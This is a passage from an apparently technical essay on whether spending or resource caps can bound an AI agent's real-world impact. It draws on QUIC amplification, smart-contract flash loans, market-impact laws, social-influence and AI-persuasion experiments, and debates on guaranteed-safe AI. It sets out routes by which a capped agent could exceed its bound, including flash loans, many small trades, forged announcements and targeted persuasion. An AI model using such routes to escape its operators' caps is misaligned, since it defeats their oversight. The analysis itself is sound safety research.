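| --- | --- | --- |
| Average factor | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Servers above 3 | about 20% | 9% |

The fall from 61% to 20% does not necessarily show progress, because Nawrocki and colleagues counted domains, while Buchet and Pelsser counted each address once. A single address can host over two million domains. Cloudflare's servers still had an average amplification factor of 5.3 on IPv4. The averages for all servers are below 3, but an agent can choose servers that exceed 3, and a few exceeded 10.

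Buchet and Pelsser also tested what happens when a client changes its address in the middle of a connection. When they counted everything the client had sent, including the setup messages, 99% of the servers that sent more than a check of the new address returned less than they had received. When they counted only what the client sent after the change, a few servers exceeded the limit of 3, so whether those servers amplify at all depends on which input is counted.

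A 2024 proposal would have raised the limit to 5, closer to what popular sites already do. Almost every server that Buchet and Pelsser found above 3 was also above 5, so the change would have made few of them compliant. *Enc53* (2026), a design for secure domain lookups, still gives the limit as 3 and shows why it is becoming harder to meet. Signatures that resist quantum computers are larger, which makes the server's first reply larger. For the server to be allowed to send enough data, a client has to send 4 to 5 kilobytes, compared with about 100 bytes for an ordinary lookup. Even then, some replies exceed the limit, and the server has to stop and wait.

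A server can avoid most of the problem by sending a short message first and continuing only if the client answers it. Buchet and Pelsser found that about 30% of the IPv4 servers that replied did this, but the practice is uneven. *Using QUIC backscatter to infer hypergiant deployment configurations* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that such messages made up only 3% of the packets it observed from Cloudflare in 2025. The large providers prefer speed, and the check delays the connection by one more exchange.

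Anyone who builds both the client and the server can use a stricter design. In *HqcLethe* (2026), a protocol for very small servers, the client pads every request until it is at least as long as the reply, so the amplification factor can't exceed 1. The padding accounts for 13% to 15% of the bytes in a session.

### One packet that counts 128 times

A limit on each part adds up to a limit on the whole only if no two parts count the same input. In *QUIC action*, Chow, Slater and colleagues describe a case at Cloudflare where this condition failed. Each server ran many worker processes, and a packet sent to certain addresses reached all of them. Each worker counted the packet as its own input and replied.

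Suppose a machine has 128 workers and each one strictly obeys the limit. Each has received 1,200 bytes and may send 3,600, so together they may send 460,800 bytes in answer to a single 1,200-byte packet, a factor of 384. Similarly, Chow and colleagues estimate that a typical machine with 128 processor cores could send 384 replies per packet.

The fault was in how the machine delivered packets, which the QUIC standard doesn't control. A reviewer who tested the workers one by one would have passed them all. Outside researchers found the fault by measuring, and Cloudflare has since fixed it. Chow and colleagues warn that other companies with a similar setup may have the same fault.

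### An environment whose rules are public

Nobody knows all the parts of the internet, but a world model of smart contracts can be very nearly exact. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, and it pays out only as its code directs. Anyone can read the code and the balances, and every computer maintaining the ledger runs the code the same way.

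*Clockwork Finance* (2021) introduces a measure of impact for this setting, called extractable value. It is the largest profit that a participant can make from a given state s of the ledger:

EV(s) = max, over all permitted sequences of transactions, of (the participant's money afterwards − the participant's money before)

This is a worst-case response with profit as the impact. It fits an agent that wants money, but it doesn't count vandalism. If a participant destroys 50,000 dollars of other people's savings without profiting, the extracted value is zero.

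Earlier tools looked for the best use of known strategies, so they could find profitable sequences of transactions but couldn't rule out others. *Clockwork Finance* translates the contracts into a formal model and uses verification software to reason about every sequence the model permits. The largest profit among those sequences is an upper bound for those contracts. This is difficult because the number of sequences grows so quickly. Ten transactions can occur in 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion.

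### How a new contract raises the bound

The upper bound covers only the contracts in the model, and anyone can publish another one. Here is an invented example.

An exchange contract with no trading fees holds 100,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars. It buys and sells tokens so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. The price of a token is the contract's dollars divided by its tokens, which is 1 dollar at the start. If a trader pays in 100,000 dollars, the trader gets 50,000 tokens, the exchange is left with 200,000 dollars and 50,000 tokens, and the price rises to 4 dollars. If the trader sells the tokens back at once, the exchange returns the 100,000 dollars. For a trader who starts with only dollars, the extractable value is zero.

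Now somebody publishes a betting contract that holds 50,000 dollars and pays it all to the first person who claims it while the exchange's price is at least 4 dollars. The trader makes the same round trip as before, claims the money halfway through and ends up 50,000 dollars richer. Both contracts run exactly as coded, and nobody has changed the exchange.

*Clockwork Finance* tests for this by comparing extractable value before and after a contract is added. A new contract is ε-composable if it multiplies that value by at most 1 + ε. The betting contract fails for every ε because it raises the extractable value from zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

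### Loans repaid within one transaction

A spending cap still seems to help in this example. An agent needs $100,000 to move the price to 4, even for a moment, so an agent with less than that can't claim the bet.

But a blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and it either completes as a whole or has no effect apart from its fee. A lending contract can therefore lend to a stranger without collateral, provided the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the ledger undoes the loan along with every other step. This kind of loan is called a flash loan.

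Suppose such a lender opens with 100,000 dollars to lend, charges no interest, and the fee for a transaction is 20 dollars. The agent borrows the money, moves the price, claims the bet, moves the price back and repays the loan. The most it can extract, before the fee, is:

| Contracts on the ledger | Cap of $20 | Cap of $99,000 | Cap of $100,020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange | $0 | $0 | $0 |
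| Exchange and bet | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Exchange, bet and lender | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The lender loses nothing and doesn't increase how much a rich participant can extract. But it reduces the money a capped agent needs for a 50,000-dollar impact from 100,000 dollars to 20, so any cap that lets the agent make transactions now allows the full impact.

The change doesn't even require a new contract. If the lender has only 60,000 dollars, the agent can push the price no higher than 2.56 dollars, and the bet is safe. It stops being safe if a saver, who may not know about the bet, deposits another 40,000 dollars with the lender.

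An operator can respond by metering borrowed money as well as the agent's own. If no transaction may move more than 90,000 dollars in total, the price stays below 4 again. The operator has to check the whole transaction before the agent submits it, because afterwards the agent's balance shows only the fee and the profit. Without this check, the only bound left is a ceiling equal to the amount of money that the contracts within the agent's reach can lose.

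### Contracts that others can't make more vulnerable

Extractable value is a poor test of whether a newcomer is dangerous to others. A contract that gives $1,000 to whoever asks first raises extractable value by $1,000 but harms only the person who funded it.

Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2023), in *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference*, give a definition that separates the two cases. (DeFi is decentralised finance, meaning financial services built from smart contracts, and MEV is a common abbreviation for extractable value.) Choose a group of contracts to protect and compare two numbers:

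- the most that an adversary can make the group lose by using any contract on the ledger
- the most that an adversary can make the group lose by using only contracts in the group

If the two numbers are equal, outside contracts give an adversary no extra power over the group, so the rest of the ledger doesn't interfere with it. The giveaway passes because it loses 1,000 dollars either way. The betting contract fails because an adversary without access to the exchange can't make it lose anything, but one with access can make it lose 50,000 dollars. The measure also covers vandalism, because it counts the group's loss rather than the adversary's profit.

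*A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for non-interference and rules for checking it piece by piece. It applies them to several common financial contracts. Under certain conditions, non-interference still holds when contracts are added to or removed from the rest of the ledger, as a lasting guarantee requires.

Changing the protected group is less safe. Adding a contract can break non-interference, and the paper shows that removing one can break it too. In the betting example, if the group contains both the exchange and the bet, an adversary confined to the group can already do everything that matters, so the two numbers are equal. If the exchange is removed from the group, it becomes an outside contract that an adversary can use against the bet.

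The result also depends on how much money the adversary has. An adversary with 20 dollars and no lender on the ledger can't make the bet lose anything by either route, so the bet passes. It fails as soon as a lender appears. For a guarantee to hold when new lenders appear, the analyst has to assume from the start that the adversary can raise any sum, and the proof then doesn't use a cap on the agent's own funds.

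### Keeping a bound when anyone can add a part

The QUIC limit can be stated in one sentence and tested on a server with one message, but it is hard to enforce. According to Buchet and Pelsser, over 12 million addresses answered QUIC messages in 2024, up from 2 million in 2021, and no authority disconnects those that break the rule. A software update may also make a server's test result out of date. For an agent that can contact any server, the claim that γ = 3 is false, and a larger safe value can't be inferred from the measured violations.

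Smart contracts execute their rules automatically, and software can verify a bound against the code that will run. Stating a useful bound is harder, because one has to choose whose losses count and how much money the adversary can raise. A stranger can't rewrite an existing exchange contract or betting contract, but can publish a new contract that makes them dangerous to each other or affordable to attack.

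In both environments, the operator has more control over the agent's connections than over the environment. If a firewall lets an agent directly contact only 50 servers, the operator can test all 50 and repeat the tests after each update. With contracts, a list of permitted calls has to include whatever those contracts call or read in turn, or the analysis of the bet will omit the exchange.

Forster points out that attackers couldn't amplify traffic using forged return addresses if every network refused to send such packets. According to figures Rossow cites, a quarter of networks still allowed them in July 2013, and Buchet and Pelsser don't expect the practice to end soon. But the operator of one agent needs only that agent's own network to block forged packets. The servers' replies then go back to the agent, however strongly the servers amplify. This protection fails if the agent rents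 a machine on a network that doesn't block forged packets.

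## Testing the bound against open social environments

Measurement is the only way to find out how strongly people amplify an input. Unlike servers and smart contracts, people don't run code that someone can inspect, and they can copy one another, change their minds or work out what an agent is doing.

The best measurements come from stock exchanges, which record every order and every price. When an agent buys shares, the price tends to rise, so we can treat the order as the input and the change in the price, or in the total value of the company's shares, as the impact.

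### The square-root law

Large investors usually split a purchase or sale into many small orders spread over minutes or hours. Traders call the whole series a metaorder. On average, a metaorder moves the price by

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the total number traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility (roughly the size of an ordinary day's price change), and Y is a number near 1. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, count this law among the most robust regularities in the study of markets, since it holds across many kinds of asset, exchanges and periods. An order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it runs has about the same effect on the price as one of equal size that makes up 1%, so slowing an agent's trading would not reduce its average effect.

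The most complete test is Sato and Kanazawa's survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, last revised in December 2025. They had every order from every trading account for eight years, with labels that let them follow each account, whereas most earlier studies used the records of one firm or a group of investors. They treated consecutive orders in the same direction by the same trader on the same day as one metaorder, and kept stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders, which gave them 2,299 data sets. A stock counted twice if it qualified both before and after a change to the exchange's system in 2015.

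For each data set, Sato and Kanazawa fitted the price change to (Q/V)^δ without assuming that δ is 1/2. Earlier studies had reported values of δ from 0.4 to 0.7. The average δ in Tokyo was 0.489. To see how much the estimates would vary by chance, they also simulated price changes that followed an exact square root, using the real timing of the orders. The measured exponents agreed with 1/2 within statistical error, both for individual stocks and for 1,293 traders.

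Two results suggest that buying itself moves the price, even when the buyer has no reason to expect a rise. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reports that the hedge fund Capital Fund Management placed purely random trades in 2010 and 2011, and that their short-term impact was indistinguishable from that of its ordinary trades. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The “double” square-root law*, shuffled the trader labels in the Tokyo data to create artificial metaorders that nobody had planned, and these followed the same curve as the real ones.

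The prefactor Y is less certain than the exponent. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed metaorders from 178 days of anonymous trading in Apple shares. A square-root curve fitted much better than a straight line, with a prefactor of 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Because the cap is inversely proportional to the square of Y, that correction alone would make the permitted order about four times as large.

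### A worked example

Suppose the daily volatility is 2% and Y is 1. The law then gives these average price changes:

| Order, as a share of daily volume | Price change | Price change per 1% of daily volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 20% |

The second order is a hundredth the size of the first but has a tenth of the effect, so it moves the price ten times as much per share. As with other power laws whose exponent is below 1, the slope grows without limit as order size approaches zero. If the law holds for arbitrarily small orders, the average response therefore has no Lipschitz constant near zero.

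A cap can still keep the average price change at or below 0.1%, provided the agent trades at most (0.1/2)² = 0.25% of the daily volume.

But the smallest orders may not follow the square-root law. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2018), in *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact*, studied 8 million metaorders in US shares and found that price impact is roughly proportional to order size below about 0.1% of daily volume. If the curve were a straight line everywhere below 0.1%, the 0.01% order in the table would move the price by 0.006% instead of 0.02%, and the slope would stay finite as order size approaches zero.

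*Co-impact* (2018) found that measured impact levels off at a positive value for orders below about 0.01% of daily volume. It attributes this to investors tending to trade in the same direction at the same time, so that a tiny order appears to cause a price change that other people's orders produced. If the tiny order did cause the change, the plateau would be an offset β that no cap could remove. In Tokyo, Maitrier and colleagues found that the impact of even single orders follows the square-root law once the market has had time to absorb them, although some stocks show a plateau at very small sizes, perhaps because prices can only move in fixed steps.

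Whether a Lipschitz constant exists at zero is unsettled. This matters less than it seems for setting a cap on the average effect, because the square-root curve lies above the straight line for small orders. A cap based on that curve is therefore cautious if Bucci and colleagues are right. It would be too loose only if the plateau were a real effect of the order.

### Spreading the budget over many shares

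The square root makes large orders inefficient at moving prices, and an agent can avoid this by making many small orders in different shares.

An agent has 500,000 dollars to spend on shares in 100 companies, each worth 10 billion dollars. Bouchaud puts a day's trading at about 1/200 of a company's value, which is 50 million dollars here. If the agent spends everything on one company, its order is 1% of the daily volume and raises that company's value by 0.2%, or 20 million dollars. If it spends 5,000 dollars on each company instead, each order is 0.01% of the daily volume and raises that company's value by 0.02%, or 2 million dollars, for a total of 200 million dollars.

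Spreading the budget across n similar companies multiplies the summed effect by √n, or about 63 for 4,000 companies, provided the purchases don't affect one another. A cap calculated from a single share's curve therefore fails if the agent can trade in others. If the effect of small orders is instead proportional to their size, as Bucci and colleagues found, the total for 100 companies is about 63 million dollars, and spreading the money across more companies doesn't increase it.

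Even the undivided order adds 40 dollars of market value for each dollar spent. With slightly different typical figures, Bouchaud calculates about 25 dollars. Most of this fades, and Bouchaud expects the lasting effect for a single company to be about 1 dollar of value per dollar spent, however much is spent. The safe cap therefore depends on whether a price that is wrong for a day counts as impact, and on how one counts a rise in market value, which makes shareholders richer on paper and costs later buyers more.

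### A dollar into the whole market

An agent can buy into the stock market as a whole by buying a little of every stock. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that moving 1 dollar from bonds into US shares raises the total value of the market by about 5 dollars, with a range of 3 to 8. Most standard models predict an effect about 100 times smaller.

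The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, say 80%. If an extra dollar of demand raises the value of shares by a dollar, the funds' target for shares rises by 80 cents, so they hold on to most of the gain instead of selling, which pushes prices up again. The total rise in value is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 dollars. This is the small-gain formula with a loop gain of 0.8. If the funds had to keep 90% in shares, the total would be 10 dollars.

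To estimate the actual multiplier, Gabaix and Koijen needed changes in demand unrelated to economic news. They took changes in demand from large institutions or sectors, removed the part common to all investors, and measured how the market moved in response to the rest. The effect was long-lasting, and the multiplier stayed near 5 in different data sets.

van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2025), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that estimates of how investors respond to prices can be wrong by orders of magnitude. The problem is that a share's value to an investor includes what it will sell for later. If something raises the price for two years, investors have little reason to sell today, because they can sell at the higher price next month. A researcher who sees them hold on may conclude that they don't care about prices. In one of their calculations,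 the measured sensitivity is 1/730 of the true one.

*Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* (He, Kondor and Li, 2025) identifies a different fault. A large purchase also changes how risky the shares are, so it alters the demand curve the researcher is trying to measure. In the paper's model, the measured slope is about 40% of the true one, and testing with tiny purchases doesn't remove the error.

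Van Binsbergen and colleagues find that permanent purchases can plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more even when investors are very sensitive to prices, so these criticisms don't show that the multiplier is small. Their point that no single multiplier describes a market is more serious for a spending cap. Suppose a central bank promises to buy enough shares in a year's time to raise the price by 1% for one day. If investors believe it, the price rises today, before the bank has bought anything, so the impact per dollar spent so far is infinite.

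An agent with 100 dollars can't make that promise credibly by itself. But it might forge an announcement from someone who can, or persuade a company's spokesperson to make one. The cap on its trading account would then not limit the size of the price change.

### Votes and songs

For opinion and attention there is no law as well tested as the square root, but there are large randomised experiments.

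*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly assigned new comments an initial up-vote, a down-vote or neither. The up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

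The 25% increase is not a gain γ, although it looks like strong amplification of an input as small as one up-vote. The number of points added depends on the score the comment would otherwise have reached. If a comment would have ended with 8 points, 25% is 2 points. If the same percentage applied to a comment heading for 1,000 points, one vote would add 250. The experiment gives an average over comments, so it neither establishes nor rules out that popular comments respond this way. It also doesn't show what 100 votes would do.

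Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how people influence one another's taste in music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided them among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. The University of Vermont's lecture slides *Fame and fate* (2020) give the number of songs as 48 and describe two versions of the experiment, one with weak social influence and one with strong.

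The same songs didn't win in every world, so success depended on more than quality. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made hits harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly.

In a simple model, two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Of the next 9,000 listeners, 4,500 choose song A on average. If an agent first adds one fake download to A, that average rises to 6,000, an increase of 1,500. If the agent instead adds the fake download when each song already has 500, the average number of the next 9,000 listeners who choose A rises by only about 4.5.

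In the model, a click at the start has over 300 times the effect of the same click made later. With 90,000 later listeners, that early click would produce 15,000 extra downloads, and a larger audience would produce more, so no single limit on amplification holds for every audience size. The model exaggerates the effect because real listeners also care about quality. Still, an experiment that adds clicks at random times would mostly measure the weaker, later clicks.

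### Conversations with a persuasive AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues.

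An average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points. Training a model to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt increased it by up to 27%, while adapting the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive combination moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among those who had at first disagreed with the statement. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

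A token budget does little to limit this, because a better prompt can use the same number of tokens as a worse one. If an operator measured 9.4 points and used that as a bound, the bound would be too low by a factor of nearly three for an agent that chose the best method and talked only to people who disagreed. The figure for such an agent, 26.1 points, is only the highest average reported among the methods and groups.

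The effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas most people close an unwanted chat window. A change in someone's rating also doesn't necessarily change their vote.

### What the averages leave out

A catastrophe can be too rare to show up in an average. Suppose one order in a million sets off a panic that cuts a share price by 10%. This changes the average effect by 0.00001 percentage points, too little to detect next to an average of 0.2%. A data set of 8 million orders would contain about eight such panics, which are what matter for the worst-case response, but researchers would have trouble telling them from falls caused by news.

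The measurements also come from ordinary conditions. Bouchaud limits the square-root law to orders that are small compared with total trading and neither very fast nor very slow, and notes that data outside this range are scarce. Sato and Kanazawa excluded days on which the exchange's emergency limits applied, because major news usually causes the large price moves on those days. Excluding them is sensible when measuring an exponent, but those days matter most when setting a cap.

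Ordinary experience has misled people about markets before. Bouchaud recalls that in the 1980s traders thought an order for 2% of daily volume would move the price by perhaps 0.01%. With a volatility of 2% and a prefactor of 1, the square-root law gives 0.28%. Bouchaud attributes the October 1987 crash in share prices to automatic hedging by computer-guided programs, which sold as prices fell and so pushed them down further.

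Trading data also have a bias that an ordinary random sample wouldn't. Big investors lose money when their own orders move the price, so they split and time those orders to keep the effect small. The data therefore describe people who were trying to have a low impact. An agent that wanted to move the price could instead trade when few others were trading, or just above a price at which many automatic sell orders were waiting. As with the electric heaters, the effects of typical inputs are a poor guide to the effects of inputs chosen to have a large impact.

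Knowing why the square-root law holds might show where it stops, but Bouchaud and colleagues describe the question as still very much open. One recent theory, by Julius Bonart, relies on the market getting used to each investor's regular stream of orders. On one reading, the law need not hold for a single order that comes long after the investor's last one, which is the kind of order a capped agent that trades once would place. In a model that Bouchaud and colleagues solve, the impact of such an order grows as its size raised to a power between 1/2 and 1, so large orders have more impact than the square-root law predicts. They doubt that real markets behave this way, since their firm's data don't seem to fit, but they plan to check again.

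### People change once they know the policy

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that one can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from past behaviour, because people chose that behaviour under the old policy. Once they understand the new policy, they act differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

An example from van Binsbergen and colleagues shows how badly a measurement can fail for this reason. A central bank announces that it will keep a share's price 1% higher for exactly one year, and the price jumps at once. For most of the year, investors have no reason to change their holdings, since they expect the same returns as before from a higher starting price. A tester who checked those holdings after six months would see no reaction and might conclude that supporting the price is nearly free. Just before the year ends, everyone expects a 1% fall and tries to sell,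 and the bank has to buy huge quantities to keep its promise.

Other people can learn both an AI agent's strategy and its cap. If users of a news site find out that agents cast up-votes, they may ignore early votes, and the 25% effect would shrink. If traders find out that an agent buys at three o'clock every day, they may buy at half past two and push the price up before the agent buys. Knowing the cap can also help someone exploit the agent, because it reveals when the agent will run out of money.

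By the Lucas critique, an upper limit on amplification measured before people learned about the agent may not hold afterwards. Repeating the experiment doesn't show whether the limit will hold, because people can learn from the repetition too. The critique doesn't imply that amplification is always larger than measured, since people often push back, as they did against the false down-votes.

### Whether natural ceilings are low enough

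People's responses have limits because there are finitely many people, with finite money and 24 hours in a day. Laws and exchange rules also limit some reactions. These limits don't depend on how people think, so the Lucas critique doesn't apply to them. They are valid upper limits on ω(R) at every cap, but they are very high.

Suppose an operator will accept at most 100,000 dollars of harm, and values people's time at 30 dollars an hour. With invented figures, some ceilings are:

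| What limits the harm | Calculation | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's shares can't fall below zero | All of $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The exchange stops a share from moving more than 15% in a day | 15% of $10 billion | $1.5 billion in one day |
| A site has a million users who spend half an hour a day on it | 500,000 hours | $15 million a day |
| The site shows each user one 10-second message a day from the agent | 2,778 hours | $83,333 a day |
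| A closed forum has 200 members who spend half an hour a day on it | 100 hours | $3,000 a day |

The limits set by total wealth and by a large public's attention are far too high to be useful. The exchange enforces its rule automatically, which makes it more reliable than a law that only punishes people afterwards. But the rule resets each morning, so a company whose value falls 15% a day would still lose 80% of it in ten days.

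The last two ceilings pass for a single day. Over 30 days the forum still passes, at 90,000 dollars, but the site with one message a day reaches 2.5 million dollars and fails. Both figures count only the time people spend reading. If each forum member has 50,000 dollars in savings and the agent promotes a fraudulent investment, the ceiling for the 200 members is 10 million dollars. Members can also share the message outside the forum, and then the population limit is no longer 200.

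Population is an especially weak limit on impact when a few people can decide an outcome for everyone. In an election with 50 million voters and a margin of 10,000, getting 5,001 people to switch from the winning side to the losing side reverses the result. The agent can't persuade more than 50 million voters, but that limit doesn't help determine whether it can persuade 5,001. If each attempt at persuasion costs 1 cent and one in a hundred succeeds, persuading 5,001 people costs about $5,000.

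A ceiling this high gives a useful bound on the expected loss only if the probability of disaster is also bounded. That second bound is much harder to establish, because it has to hold when the agent chooses its own inputs and people may react to the agent in ways that no past experiment recorded.

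## Can a world model of an open environment contain a trustworthy bound?

A computer can check a proof against a world model, but it can't check whether the model's amplification bound holds in the world. Even with an exact model, no algorithm can always tell whether a finite bound exists. In an open environment, it is also unclear whether the model is right. Some researchers think careful modelling can make a bound trustworthy even when parts of the environment are unknown. Others think the unknown parts leave the guarantee with little value.

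### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The last column applies their ranking to a resource cap:

| Level | World model | What it could establish about amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing that a reviewer can inspect |
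| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Estimates from simulated runs |
| 2 | A trained generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote | A bound with a probability attached, if the generator covers the true environment |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A bound as reliable as the experts' knowledge |
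| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A bound such as the one on the energy that a passive object can return |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | That the agent never exceeds its cap, but not that its impact is limited |

Level 5 is the most rigorous, but it can't supply an amplification bound. In some possible world the light switch opens a floodgate, so nobody can prove that flipping it is harmless in all possible worlds.

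One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model their own sensors at level 5, but concede that social phenomena can't be modelled that rigorously. They also doubt that people can hand-write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Such models would have to come from machine learning, and many learning methods produce wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

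Their remedy is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it explains the data. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so they use approximations that improve as computation increases. But if every candidate shows the light switch connected only to the lamp, extra computation will only shift weight among models that share the same mistake.

### Answers to the objection from chaos

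An obvious objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 1,000, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

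This approach correctly weakens the guarantee when the model is less reliable. But someone has to supply ε, and in an open environment ε has to cover parts that nobody has thought of. It also has to hold for the actions the agent chooses, because a model that is wrong about one action in a thousand will be wrong at every step if the agent keeps choosing that action.

They also reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. An operator who dismisses all world models but relies on a 100-dollar cap is assuming that 100 dollars can't do much damage. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

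This is a good answer to anyone who thinks they can avoid assumptions. But it doesn't show that assumptions about the environment are as easy to support as the assumptions behind other methods. Writing assumptions down also doesn't reveal the ones nobody thought of.

### One predictable lever or a limit on every lever

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection by noting that the scenarios that worry people most involve an AI that makes complicated plans and reliably carries them out. They infer that if AI can become that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models of it.

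If an agent can foresee the result of aiming a hurricane weeks ahead, a verifier with the same knowledge and computing power could foresee it too. The argument therefore works against someone who fears that an agent will do this but also believes that nobody could ever forecast such a hurricane.

But the agent needs only one lever whose effect it can predict, while the verifier needs a limit on the effect of every lever. Suppose a control room has 1,000 unlabelled switches, and the agent learns from a page of the manual that switch 417 opens the floodgate. It can now open the floodgate without knowing what the other switches do. A verifier who reads the same page can disconnect switch 417, but still has no limit on what the other 999 switches do, and the agent may find another page later.

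An agent can also get reliable results without a model that predicts them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. Controllers can similarly hold a chaotic system near a chosen cycle. An agent that tries something, watches what people do and adjusts may carry out a long plan that neither it nor a verifier could have predicted at the start.

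Even if the agent has an accurate model, that model may be inside a neural network that nobody can read, which is level 1 in the table.

The verifier's task is easier than the agent's in one respect, because limiting what an environment can do doesn't require predicting what it will do. The chaotic pendulum in its glass case, for example, is unpredictable but harmless. The existence of a capable agent is therefore evidence about whether people can predict an environment, but not about whether they can bound it.

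### Objections to formal guarantees

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several criticisms, many of them from Andrew Dickson. He argues that a proof about a model is at best a proof about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

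Dickson also objects that a proof about the world needs detailed data on its initial conditions, which people rarely have. For a cap, such data are needed to find the offset β. An engineer can read the level of the lake behind a dam, but it is much harder to measure how close a crowd is to panic before an agent posts a rumour.

Dickson adds that any guarantees would last only briefly. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful, since an operator can renew them or switch to a simpler backup controller. That helps if the agent's effects stop when it does, but a rumour it started can keep spreading after the guarantee expires.

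Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to analyse. This objection doesn't affect a resource cap, because the proof covers every behaviour within the cap and so doesn't require analysing the weights.

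Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection does affect it. The objection is that adding a world model, a specification and a verifier doesn't solve the problem, and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

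Replacing a claim about an agent's intentions with a claim about its environment can be worthwhile if the new claim is easier to check. In a control room, a reviewer can inspect the wiring more easily than the agent's intentions. There is less to gain if the new claim is about how a million strangers will react to the agent.

Both sides seem to agree that the problem shifts to the specifications and assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the British programme, Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs. Trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

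### A model can be sound without being exact

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a safety model doesn't need to be exact. It can imply that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its value. It can also leave some quantities open, without even assigning them probabilities. It doesn't need complete initial conditions, because it can cover every starting state within a range. But it does need to be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the real system is true.

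Ammann gives the example of checking that a virus can't infect people. Ammann argues that we can rule out infection by modeling, for each protein of the virus and each protein on the surface of human cells, whether the two could let the virus in. With a hypothetical 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. Predicting how often a patient will cough, by contrast, would require an impossible amount of data and computation. The infection check would reject some useful gene therapies, because it blocks anything that might enter a cell.

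This would make the problem much smaller, but the check is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the model of each pair never misses a way into the cell. Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical of a related proposal to require DNA synthesisers to prove their products safe for humans, partly because so much of human biology is unknown. Ammann's check would also prove only a narrow claim, since a virus that destroyed the world's wheat without infecting anyone would pass.

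Ammann's other example shows how a useful model can fall short of being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans, but Ammann points out that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. A robot can misjudge one ball in a hundred and still win, but a single model error in the wrong place invalidates a worst-case bound.

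Ammann also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. The reply is that the specification can be modest, for example by naming states the system must not enter. This makes "safe" easier to define, but the model still has to include every route into those states.

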